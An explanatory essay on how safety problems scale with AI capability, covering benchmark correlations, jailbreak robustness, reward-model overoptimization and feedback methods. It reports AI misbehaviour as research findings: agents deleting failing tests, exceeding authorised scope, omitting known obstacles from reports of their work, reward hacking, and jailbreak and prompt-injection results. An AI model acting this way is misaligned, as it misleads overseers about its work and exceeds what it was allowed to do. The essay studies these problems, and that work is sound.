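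*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a forum post that accompanied a longer paper, recommends that researchers work on safety properties that don't improve along with general capability. AI companies will keep making their models more capable whatever safety researchers do, and this will deliver most of the improvement in the properties that do depend on capability. In the paper's tests of dozens of open models, about half the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability.

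Two further reasons support this advice. Safety teams may have only a small compute budget when AI systems take over much of AI research, and they would waste it by pursuing goals that amount to making models smarter. adamk and colleagues think that intuitive arguments have been poor at predicting which problems scaling will solve, so researchers should measure the correlations.

However, a correlation does not explain why a property improves. One commenter on the post noted that more capable models tend to be newer, and that newer models have usually had more safety work. If honesty scores rise with capability because developers trained each generation harder for honesty, the scores may stop rising when safety researchers leave honesty to scaling. adamk agreed that the correlations do not establish causes, but defended them as a practical starting point.

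The relationship can also change as models grow. adamk and colleagues found that truthfulness correlated weakly with capability in weaker models but more strongly in stronger ones, and they consider it reasonable to expect the same of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A team that chose its problem using data from weaker models could spend years on something that scaling would soon fix.

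The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, provides a way to think about it. For each risk r, Canale models the effort needed to keep a model of size N at a fixed level of safety as:

B(N) = a × N^α

If the safety budget grows in proportion to N, the effort takes up a shrinking share when α is below 1 and a growing share when α is above 1. Canale proves that when the total effort is a sum of such terms, its exponent never falls as models grow, so measurements on small models tend to underestimate the effort that larger models will need.

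A hypothetical problem with two causes shows how this happens. Correcting the common cause takes N^0.5 units of effort, and correcting the rare one takes 0.01 × N^1.2. The smallest model has a budget of 1.

| Model size and budget | Effort on the common cause | Effort on the rare cause | Total as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 101% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 40 | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 158,000 | 16% |

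The burden falls from 101% of the budget to 7% as model size increases to 1,000, but its share starts to rise again at a size of about 2,700. A researcher who measured models only up to size 1,000 might well conclude that scaling was solving the problem.

### Choosing solutions that improve with compute

The advice about solutions is to prefer methods that make a system safer as more compute goes into them. A method that needs a fixed number of expert hours for each behaviour it checks will fall behind as models do more, while a method that runs on compute can scale with them.

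Several proposed safety methods are meant to improve with more compute. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, and a longer debate should give the judge more reason to trust the outcome. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, so the model can think longer about a difficult request. Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an action leads to catastrophe, and its estimates should approach the correct ones as it computes more. Some interpretability tools also explain more of a model when given more compute.

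The two recommendations are compatible because they refer to different uses of compute. The advice about problems concerns the compute that companies use to make models more capable, and the advice about solutions concerns compute used deliberately for safety. A team can follow both by picking a problem that ordinary training doesn't solve and looking for a method that makes progress on it with more compute. adamk and colleagues describe the ideal result as a training technique that ties more safety properties to capability. Once such a technique is in general use, the problem no longer needs special attention.

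A method can improve with compute but do so too slowly to be useful. If ten times the compute halves the rate of failures, cutting failures a thousandfold takes about ten billion times the compute. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of alignment from human feedback, argues that the scaling is even worse when developers try to represent a large, varied population and keep the model robust at the same time. It finds that beyond roughly a million people, the computation required grows faster than any polynomial, and adding data and compute eventually makes matters worse. This applies to guaranteeing both properties together, though, and a model can be useful with weaker guarantees.

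A method that improves steadily towards an unsafe limit is more worrying. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict people's ratings, and a second model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. With more of this training, the score keeps rising, but the real quality of the outputs eventually falls because the second model has learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. A larger reward model delays the decline. More compute therefore helps when it is used to improve the reward model, but can do harm when it is used to train the second model to satisfy a flawed one. Researchers also need to know where a method ends up with unlimited compute, which they cannot infer from an upward trend.

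### The missing target

All of Sutton's cases had a target that a machine could measure. A Go program wins or loses, and a speech recogniser's transcript matches the spoken words or doesn't. AlphaZero, which learned Go without studying human games, still needed the rules that define a win. In a related complaint about language models, Sutton told Patel that a system without a goal cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. In reinforcement learning the reward makes that distinction, but Sutton also called the reward function "arbitrary", meaning that it depends on the task. The bitter lesson is about how to pursue a goal. It doesn't help with specifying one, which is a large part of the alignment problem.

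Go programs could do without human strategy because the rules of the game defined success, but in alignment, human judgements often provide the only definition of success. In those cases, a developer who replaced human judgements with compute would have nothing to optimise.

Developers who want more capable models also use proxies, such as benchmark scores. They tend to find out when a proxy misleads them, because the product fails at its job and customers complain. But a model that deceives people successfully may get the same ratings and revenue as an honest one.

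More compute can make a proxy for quality useless even when the proxy doesn't change. For example, suppose a model writes several answers to each question and a judge picks the best, but one answer in a thousand is worthless and contains a trick that earns full marks from the judge. With 10 answers per question, a trick answer appears about 1% of the time, so the judge nearly always picks a good one. With 100 answers, the figure is about 10%. With 10,000, which takes a thousand times as much compute as 10, it is more than 99.9%, and the same judge almost always picks a worthless answer.

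The same example supports the reply that an imperfect proxy is good enough for much practical work. With 10 answers per question, the flawed judge is useful. The team can also read some of the winning answers, notice the trick and correct the judge. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* accepts that overseeing systems less intelligent than people should not be very hard, because a person can read a transcript and decide whether it shows a problem. For example, a competent programmer can see from the transcript that a coding agent deleted a failing test instead of fixing the program. A team can collect many such judgements, train a classifier on them and use compute to reduce the behaviour.

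This approach needs a separate audit that nobody uses for training. Canale shows that such an audit, if it raises no false alarms, can overstate the share of failures a team has corrected but never understate it. If the team has corrected C failures and U remain hidden, the true share is C/(C + U). An audit that finds X of the hidden failures gives C/(C + X), which is at least as high because X cannot exceed U. Suppose the team has corrected 90 failures, 25 remain hidden, and the audit finds 20 of them. The team's usual tests show that it has corrected 100% of known failures. The audit lowers this figure to 82%, and the true share is 78%.

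To estimate the true figure, the team could plant failures and count how many the audit catches. If it catches 80% of them, the 20 real failures it found suggest a total of 25. This estimate assumes that real failures are no harder to find than planted ones, which is plausible for a coding agent that deletes tests but much less plausible for a model that is more capable than its auditors and hides its failures from them.

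## Which safety problems shrink as models grow

A team that leaves a safety problem to scaling needs evidence that the problem will shrink as models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of models on tests of both capability and safety, and the advice from adamk and colleagues rests on those measurements. The title is the paper's term for presenting a general improvement in AI as progress on safety.

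### From test scores to correlations

Ren and colleagues started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores in a matrix B, with one row per model and one column per test. They rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.

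Next they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns on which the models differ most. The weights form a vector, PC₁, and a model's capabilities score is the weighted sum of its test results:

capabilities score of model i = (B × PC₁)ᵢ

This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85. Tests that separate strong models from weak ones get more weight, although adamk suspects that a plain average would have led to similar conclusions.

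The same models then took each safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues reversed the scales where necessary, so that a higher score always meant a safer model, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation with the capabilities score. For n models without ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's rank on capability and its rank on safety. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 on safety. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ is 0.9. ρ would be 1 if the two orders matched and −1 if one were the reverse of the other.

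The ability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability at that level is about as distinct from general ability as another ability test would be. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low.

They also compared safety scores directly with training compute, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models. The results were usually similar because capability and compute are closely linked. Among 27 base models, which have had pretraining but no chat training, the capabilities score correlated with training compute at 0.965.

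### Results by area

The half of the safety benchmarks that tracked capability closely came from several different areas. These are some of the results for chat models:

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading long texts, used in oversight research | QuALITY | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 | 0.82 |
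| Robustness to a fixed set of misleading questions | ANLI | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Bias in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Robustness to jailbreaks | three sets of attacks | −0.28 to −0.43 | −0.09 to −0.23 |
| Ethical conduct in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 | −0.32 |
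| Resisting sycophancy | Sycophancy | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Lack of weapons-related knowledge | WMDP, three subjects | −0.81 to −0.88 | −0.83 to −0.91 |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The negative figures mean that more capable models did worse. For WMDP this is nearly inevitable, because models score better the less they know about dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking, and more capable models generally know more. The sycophancy result is more informative, because general ability doesn't obviously require a model to agree with its user.

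The two ethics benchmarks show opposite trends as models grow. ETHICS tests whether a model recognises the right thing to do, and MACHIAVELLI tests what it does when it has a goal to pursue. Ren and colleagues suggest that knowledge may improve with scale while conduct doesn't, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring. For most of the areas, they also reviewed popular arguments for and against working on them, and found that these arguments predicted the correlations poorly.

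Results can also depend on the metric. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. One measure of calibration, the Brier score, correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, correlated at only 0.20. If c is the model's stated confidence and a is how often it is right at that confidence, the Brier score is the average of:

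(a − c)² + a(1 − a)

The Brier score, where lower is better, is the sum of two terms, the first of which is calibration error. The second shrinks as a model that is already right most of the time becomes more accurate, whether or not it is well calibrated. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is calibrated and scores 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time but always reports 85% confidence gets a better score, about 0.06, despite being miscalibrated.

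Developers sometimes report scores that correlate with capability as safety results. For example, Google DeepMind has used the unambiguous questions in BBQ, a bias benchmark, as a safety metric. Scores on those questions have a 0.77 correlation with capability. BBQ includes them only for comparison with its ambiguous questions, which are the ones that reveal bias.

A high correlation may mean that the safety property improves with capability, in which case a team can leave it alone. It may also mean that the benchmark fails to capture the property, as adamk and colleagues acknowledge, and then the team still needs to work on it. The second explanation seems to fit QuALITY, whose questions researchers use to study whether a weak supervisor can get correct answers out of a stronger model. A model's own score on those questions mostly reflects how well it reads, so the correlation of 0.89 is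 no reason to expect supervision to get easier.

### Slope, safety training and the choice of models

A commenter called nostalgebraist asked what "slope" meant in one of Ren and colleagues' diagrams. The comment suggested reporting how much each benchmark's scores vary across models alongside the correlation, or else reporting only the slope, since a benchmark lends itself to safetywashing when its scores rise a lot with capability. For an ordinary (Pearson) correlation r, the slope of the trend line is:

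slope = r × (spread of safety scores)/(spread of capability scores)

If a benchmark score rises only from 50 to 52 between the weakest model and the strongest, the correlation between score and capability can be almost perfect even though scaling barely improves the score. adamk largely agreed. Such a benchmark is less open to safetywashing, because a method aimed at the problem would usually raise the score much more than general progress does. The slope matters even more to a team choosing what to work on, because a rank correlation doesn't show when a problem will be small enough to ignore.

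The worry that newer models have simply had more safety training also applies in reverse. shash42, the commenter who raised it, pointed out that if developers start removing weapons-related knowledge from their best models, the strong negative correlation for WMDP will turn positive. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by including more models with special safety training. In reply, adamk suggested comparing only models built with the same mix of techniques.

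The base models have not been through chat training, so they provide a partial check on whether it caused these trends. Among them, TruthfulQA scores still correlated with capability at 0.70, and resistance to sycophancy at −0.66. Chat training therefore did not create either trend, although newer base models may also have had better data.

Later work found weaker and less stable relationships. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how models tend to behave as agents, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for agents, found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and results on misalignment tests across 21 models. Adding 19 newer models weakened it to −0.16, and among six of the new ones it was +0.54. With so few models,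 chance could explain the whole change.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that capability tests with the same label rank models in similar orders, but that safety tests labelled "refusal" or "bias" often don't. Some pairs had correlations near or below zero. A finding about one bias benchmark may therefore not apply to another. The tests aren't necessarily bad, because bias may be several different things.

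*Safety, or Just Capability?* also measured correlations within single organisations and found that they varied in sign and averaged close to zero. A made-up example shows why pooling developers can mislead. Developer A's three models have capability scores of 30, 40 and 50 and safety scores of 60, 58 and 56. Developer B does more safety training, and its models score 60, 70 and 80 on capability and 90, 88 and 86 on safety. Across all six models, ρ is about 0.5, even though each developer's more capable models are less safe.

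A correlation across past models therefore supports only the forecast that a more capable model will probably rank higher if developers keep training models in much the same way and the benchmark still captures the property. The correlation cannot show that the trend continues beyond the range of models sampled, and several such trends have not continued.

### Trends that reversed

In 2022 a contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize collected tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. Within months, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested eleven of the tasks on even larger models and found that on six of them performance fell at first and then recovered, which complicated the view that scaling would aggravate these problems.

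One explanation is that these tasks contain an easier task that resembles the real one. Small models can't do either task, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the easier task and get the wrong answer, while large models can do the real one. A researcher who had tested only small and medium-sized models would have predicted that performance would keep falling as models grew.

Adding one worked example to the prompt also helped. On every task where performance had declined with model size, it now either levelled off or recovered in larger models. But people had to write the examples for each task, which takes expert time that scaling is supposed to save.

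Performance can also improve with model size and then get worse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the paper on the contest's results, reports this pattern on a prompt injection task, in which a model has to ignore instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The paper names susceptibility to prompt injection as a problem likely to keep growing with scale.

The early trend on TruthfulQA was a poor guide to later results. According to *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), early studies found that larger models repeated more falsehoods on the benchmark. A few years after those studies, Ren and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.81 in the opposite direction.

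### Robustness, model size and adversarial training

Experiments that vary one input at a time are better evidence than correlations across released models. Researchers have run such experiments on adversarial robustness, which is a model's ability to behave properly when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. They varied both the attacker's compute and the defender's.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained models from two families to classify text, then ran automated attacks on them with varying amounts of compute. One family, Pythia, ranged from about 8 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model had classified the text correctly before the attack, so that ordinary mistakes would not be counted as failures of robustness.

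Size alone did not reliably protect models from attacks. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

Size helped most clearly in Qwen2.5 chat models, which got steadily better at refusing harmful requests under attack as they got larger. Howe and colleagues think this is because these models had already had safety training, and larger models learn more from each example. Someone looking only at the finished chat models might credit size alone for an improvement that came from both size and safety training.

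Adversarial training means attacking a model and then training it on the attacked examples. Howe and colleagues added 200 new attacked examples in each round. On several tasks, five rounds cut the success rate of attacks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds, but each round took so much more compute that the total was higher. So scale helps most when attacked examples are scarcer than compute.

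The protection also worked against a weaker attack that the training had not included. When Howe and colleagues changed the form of the attack slightly, larger models kept more of their protection than smaller ones. After a bigger change, no model was reliably protected. This is a limitation because developers rarely know what the next attack will look like.

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted the attack compute A needed for a 2% success rate against the compute D spent on adversarial training. On a logarithmic plot the relationship was roughly a straight line, which corresponds to:

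A = k × D^s

The slope s was below 1 for every model size, so in these experiments the attacker gained more than the defender from each doubling of compute. If s were 0.8, for example, doubling the defender's compute would multiply the compute the attacker needs by only 1.74, so an attacker who also doubled their compute would gain an advantage.

However, larger models shifted the whole line in the defender's favour. If that continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. But the defender would have to keep enlarging the model to stay ahead, and the trend comes from a spam filter with at most 12 billion parameters. The slope was also worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

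The compute needed for an attack can overstate how much size protects a model, because every attempt runs the target model and larger models take more compute to run. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that attacking the larger ones took more compute, but their resistance to jailbreaks didn't increase by as much. The benefit of size also varied with the type of attack. Together with the slightly negative correlations in Ren and colleagues' data, these results are a reason not to rely on scaling to fix jailbreaks.

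### Robustness and reasoning time

A defender can also use more compute when the model answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned before answering. The models had no adversarial training for the tasks. When a clear rule determined whether an attack had worked, the attack's success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. This was true of arithmetic problems with misleading text in the prompt and of web pages with planted instructions.

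Letting models think longer made little difference when an automated attacker could rephrase requests for help with misuse. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since much information has both harmless and harmful uses. Even human judges often disagreed about whether an answer broke the rules.

Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 people try to make o1-preview break its content policies, without telling them how much reasoning the model was using. The testers found 20 attacks that worked at each level of reasoning, and the researchers then tried the 80 attacks from the other levels at that level.

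| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of attacks from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest reasoning level roughly doubled the work for a human attacker, which is useful but far from immunity. With 80 attacks each, the differences among the top three levels in resisting attacks from other levels are too small to be meaningful.

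Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge applying a law someone else wrote. More time to think makes the judge better but doesn't remove loopholes from the law. Safety teams are then short of clear rules rather than compute, and people still have to write those rules.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same benefit in smaller open models, but only while the reasoning stayed hidden. When others could see the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. This may be because a longer chain of reasoning has more chances to include something harmful. If each step had a 0.1% chance of being harmful, a chain of 100 steps would include a harmful one about 10% of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps about 63% of the time.

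*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning also helps most when a model is already fairly robust. It proposes that reasoning helps more when an attack resembles the model's training data, and recommends a little training on attacked examples first. So inference compute probably complements adversarial training rather than replacing it. The defender also pays for the extra reasoning on every request, though the vast majority are harmless.

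Longer reasoning can make models less accurate even without an attacker. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* demonstrates this on tasks built to produce the effect, so its results don't show how common the problem is in ordinary use.

### Alignment scores across three releases in 2026

Developers publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and what risks they found. OpenAI's cards from the second half of 2026 cover three increasingly capable releases, and the alignment results got worse, then better, then stayed about the same.

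In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended during coding tasks. In September it tested this with a new evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task, which may lead it to exceed its authority. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the released product, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a figure of 0% for that model's successor.

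Capability rose in both steps, so it cannot by itself explain why this behaviour first got worse and then improved. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, so outsiders cannot separate their effects. A score of 0% also leaves no room to measure further progress. *Safety, or Just Capability?* has the same problem in its jailbreak tests, where 11 of 22 models refused every request.

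Scores on older and newer cards may also differ because the tests changed. The change log of the GPT-6 Astra card shows that OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations in September.

In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. OpenAI also found that the models had become easier to jailbreak, and partly fixed this by adjusting which high-risk requests they refuse.

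Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, that equal scores amount to a decline in safety. More capable models take on harder and riskier work and are better at noticing when they are being tested, so the same score should be less reassuring than before. The argument is reasonable, though the decline is hard to quantify. The scores are at least evidence against the hope that these behaviours improve automatically with capability.

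An outside test of the same model separated safety training from capability more cleanly. In an assessment that took less than three weeks, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra with the same underlying model but different safeguards. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, with the external filters switched off, that rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all such requests. The same model could have appeared near the bottom or at the top of a chart of refusals against capability, depending on which variant was tested.

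## Human feedback and synthetic training data

Safety training needs a signal that separates good behaviour from bad. For years that signal came mainly from people, and researchers designed their methods around the limited amount of human feedback they could afford.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, illustrates the shortage of human feedback with an office-cleaning robot. The real goal is an office that a user would be happy with after inspecting it for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so the developer relies on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot can satisfy those by hiding the mess under a rug. The paper proposed training agents that receive their true reward on only a small fraction of attempts, and suggested 10% for a first experiment.

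A year later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, got the fraction below 1%. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better one. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the agent then trained on the predicted rewards. If r is the total predicted reward for a clip, the model's prediction is:

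P(person prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

A one-point difference in reward means a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring clip. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Training on Atari games took 5,500 comparisons and had mixed results. Nobody had written a formula for a good backflip, but the researchers taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

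Christiano and colleagues put the cost of training on an Atari game at about $25 for compute and $36 for labour at the US minimum wage. They estimated that the reward model cut the human feedback needed by a factor of roughly 1,000, so without it the labour would have cost about $36,000. Once the two costs were similar, they saw little to gain from saving more labels. Saving labels would matter more if compute got cheaper. If the price of compute fell tenfold, the total would drop from $61 to $38.50, and labour would make up 94% of it.

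### Written rules in place of labels

Applied to language models, this method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It typically uses tens of thousands of human comparisons, according to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm.

Their method has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful responds to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The researchers ask it to criticise its answer according to a written principle, then rewrite it. After several rounds, they train a model on the final versions. In the second stage, this model writes two answers to each prompt, and another model picks the one that better follows a principle. Those choices replace human comparisons in training the reward model, and the rest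 works like RLHF.

Anthropic's researchers used about ten written principles to train a new assistant. Crowdworkers judged it less harmful than earlier assistants at the same level of helpfulness. Anthropic's earlier assistant had often dodged controversial questions because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts. More labels from the same people, under the same instructions, would have reinforced this habit. With written principles, the developers could change the objective by editing a sentence.

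Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about safety rules. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that reasoning models give safer answers when the prompt includes the safety policy, but that a complete policy makes every prompt very long. Developers therefore give a reasoning model the specification for each category of risk and collect its reasoning (*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, 2025). They then train a model on that reasoning so that it learns to identify and apply the relevant policy without having the policy in the prompt.

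| Method | What models supply | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Predicted ratings for most outputs | Tens of thousands of comparisons |
| Constitutional AI | Critiques, rewrites and comparisons for harm | The principles, the provocative prompts and comparisons for helpfulness |
| Deliberative alignment | Worked examples of reasoning about the rules | The rules and the categories they cover |

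Each method uses fewer human judgements, but each judgement has more influence. A badly worded principle can affect every comparison that relies on it, whereas one mistaken label among 50,000 hardly matters. Bai and colleagues admit they chose their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way and think a wider group should write future ones.

### How step-by-step grading lost its scarce input

Mathematics is an example of how quickly the value of human labels can change. A reward model can learn from whether a solution's final answer is right (outcome supervision) or whether each step is right (process supervision). A computer can check final answers, but in 2023 there was no simple way to automate checking the steps.

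In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. To get more from each label, the researchers concentrated on solutions that their reward model rated highly but that had the wrong answer. In a smaller experiment, this kind of selection made labels about 2.6 times as useful.

Lightman and colleagues tested reward models by having each choose the best of many solutions to a problem. The model trained on steps (process supervision) chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems, clearly beating the model trained on final answers (outcome supervision). On recent science and mathematics exams, the process-supervised model scored 72.9% and the outcome-supervised model 63.8%. Lightman and colleagues also saw a safety benefit in process supervision because it rewards reasoning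 that people endorse, while outcome supervision also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

Seven months later, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the labellers with compute in *Math-Shepherd*. To grade a step, they had a model finish the solution eight times from that point, and counted the step as good if at least one attempt reached the known answer. They graded the steps of about 440,000 solutions this way. Training a 7-billion-parameter model against the resulting reward model raised its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 28.6% to 33.0%. Outcome supervision, which grades only the final answer, raised it to 31.3%.

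These labels measure whether a step can lead to the right answer, which doesn't guarantee that the step is correct. If a model recovers from a faulty step 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%, so the method would label the step as good more often than not. Wang and colleagues also describe a softer label, the share of attempts that succeed, which would be about 0.1 here.

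In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong reasoning model with no step labels at all. The method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) generates 16 answers to each question, and simple rules check the final answer and the format. Each answer's training signal is its advantage over the others:

advantage = (reward − group average)/(group standard deviation)

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and a right answer earns 1 point, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The model learns to produce more answers like the right ones, whatever steps led to them. Its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

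DeepSeek had tried step-level reward models and dropped them because, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it is hard to define a step in general reasoning, hard to judge whether one is correct, and models learn to exploit a learned judge. So within two years, an expensive dataset of human labels had become largely unnecessary for training models to solve problems with known answers, as had methods for choosing which steps people should label.

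Process supervision still matters because it can make a model's reasoning readable. Training on final answers doesn't reward readable reasoning, and DeepSeek's first version mixed languages in the middle of its solutions. To fix this, the company added several thousand examples of readable reasoning and a reward for sticking to one language, though the reward slightly reduced performance.

DeepSeek also had to return to learned reward models for tasks without checkable answers. It trained one on 66,000 pairs of answers that another model had compared, and a second on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. In the final stage, it used the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because more steps could lead the model to exploit them.

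### Why more optimisation can hurt

Christiano and colleagues saw this kind of exploitation in 2017. When they collected all the human feedback at the start of training, one agent playing the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up endless rallies. They fixed this by continuing to ask people about the agent's latest behaviour throughout training.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, whose labels would have been too expensive. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's comparisons, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The gold model's score showed how much of the improvement in the smaller models' scores was real.

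They measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which indicates how far a model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. With d as the square root of this divergence, the true reward R followed one of two formulas. The first is for best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and the second is for reinforcement learning:

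R(d) = d(α − βd)

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α is roughly how fast quality improves at first, and β is how strongly the reward model's errors pull it back down. Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula to experiments with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The following values are illustrative, with α = 1 and two reward models that differ only in β:

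| Answers per question | d | True reward, β = 0.3 | True reward, β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.82 | 1.36 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 | 1.54 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 | 1.66 |

With the weaker reward model, quality peaks at about 43 answers per question. Using more compute to generate answers beyond that makes the chosen answers worse, and at 60,000 answers most of the gain has disappeared. With the better reward model, quality is still rising at that point. The highest achievable reward is α²/(4β), so halving β with α fixed doubles it.

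In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the coefficients improved smoothly as reward models got larger. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the reward models did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. A larger language model did not exploit the reward model any sooner, which is mildly reassuring, though the experiments covered only two sizes.

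Some newer methods train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. They are also prone to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods.

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to:

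√min(log M, K)

They derived this from a simplified model of choosing among random options. When they tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter judge, it fitted the results closely, including those with noisy labels.

Because the formula takes a minimum, whichever of labels or optimisation is in shorter supply limits the gain, and adding more of the other does not help. Extra labels also add surprisingly little, because the gain depends on the logarithm of their number. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 25%. Doubling the gain means raising M, the number of comparisons, to the fourth power, so a team with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. Synthetic labels make large increases affordable, but the formula suggests that most of the benefit comes from the early labels.

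Both studies also define the judge's preferences as correct, so they show how closely a reward model can follow a judge but cannot show what happens when the judge prefers the wrong answer.

### Documents that shape a model's conduct

Labels and rewards usually come late in training, after a model has learned from a lot of text about AI systems, including science fiction about machines that turn on their makers. Researchers have begun to change that earlier training data using synthetic documents.

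In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. In one version, about 1% of the training data was synthetic news articles, stories, research papers and other documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved well. They tested the models on 4,174 questions, each with an acceptable action and a tempting misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown.

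| Training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
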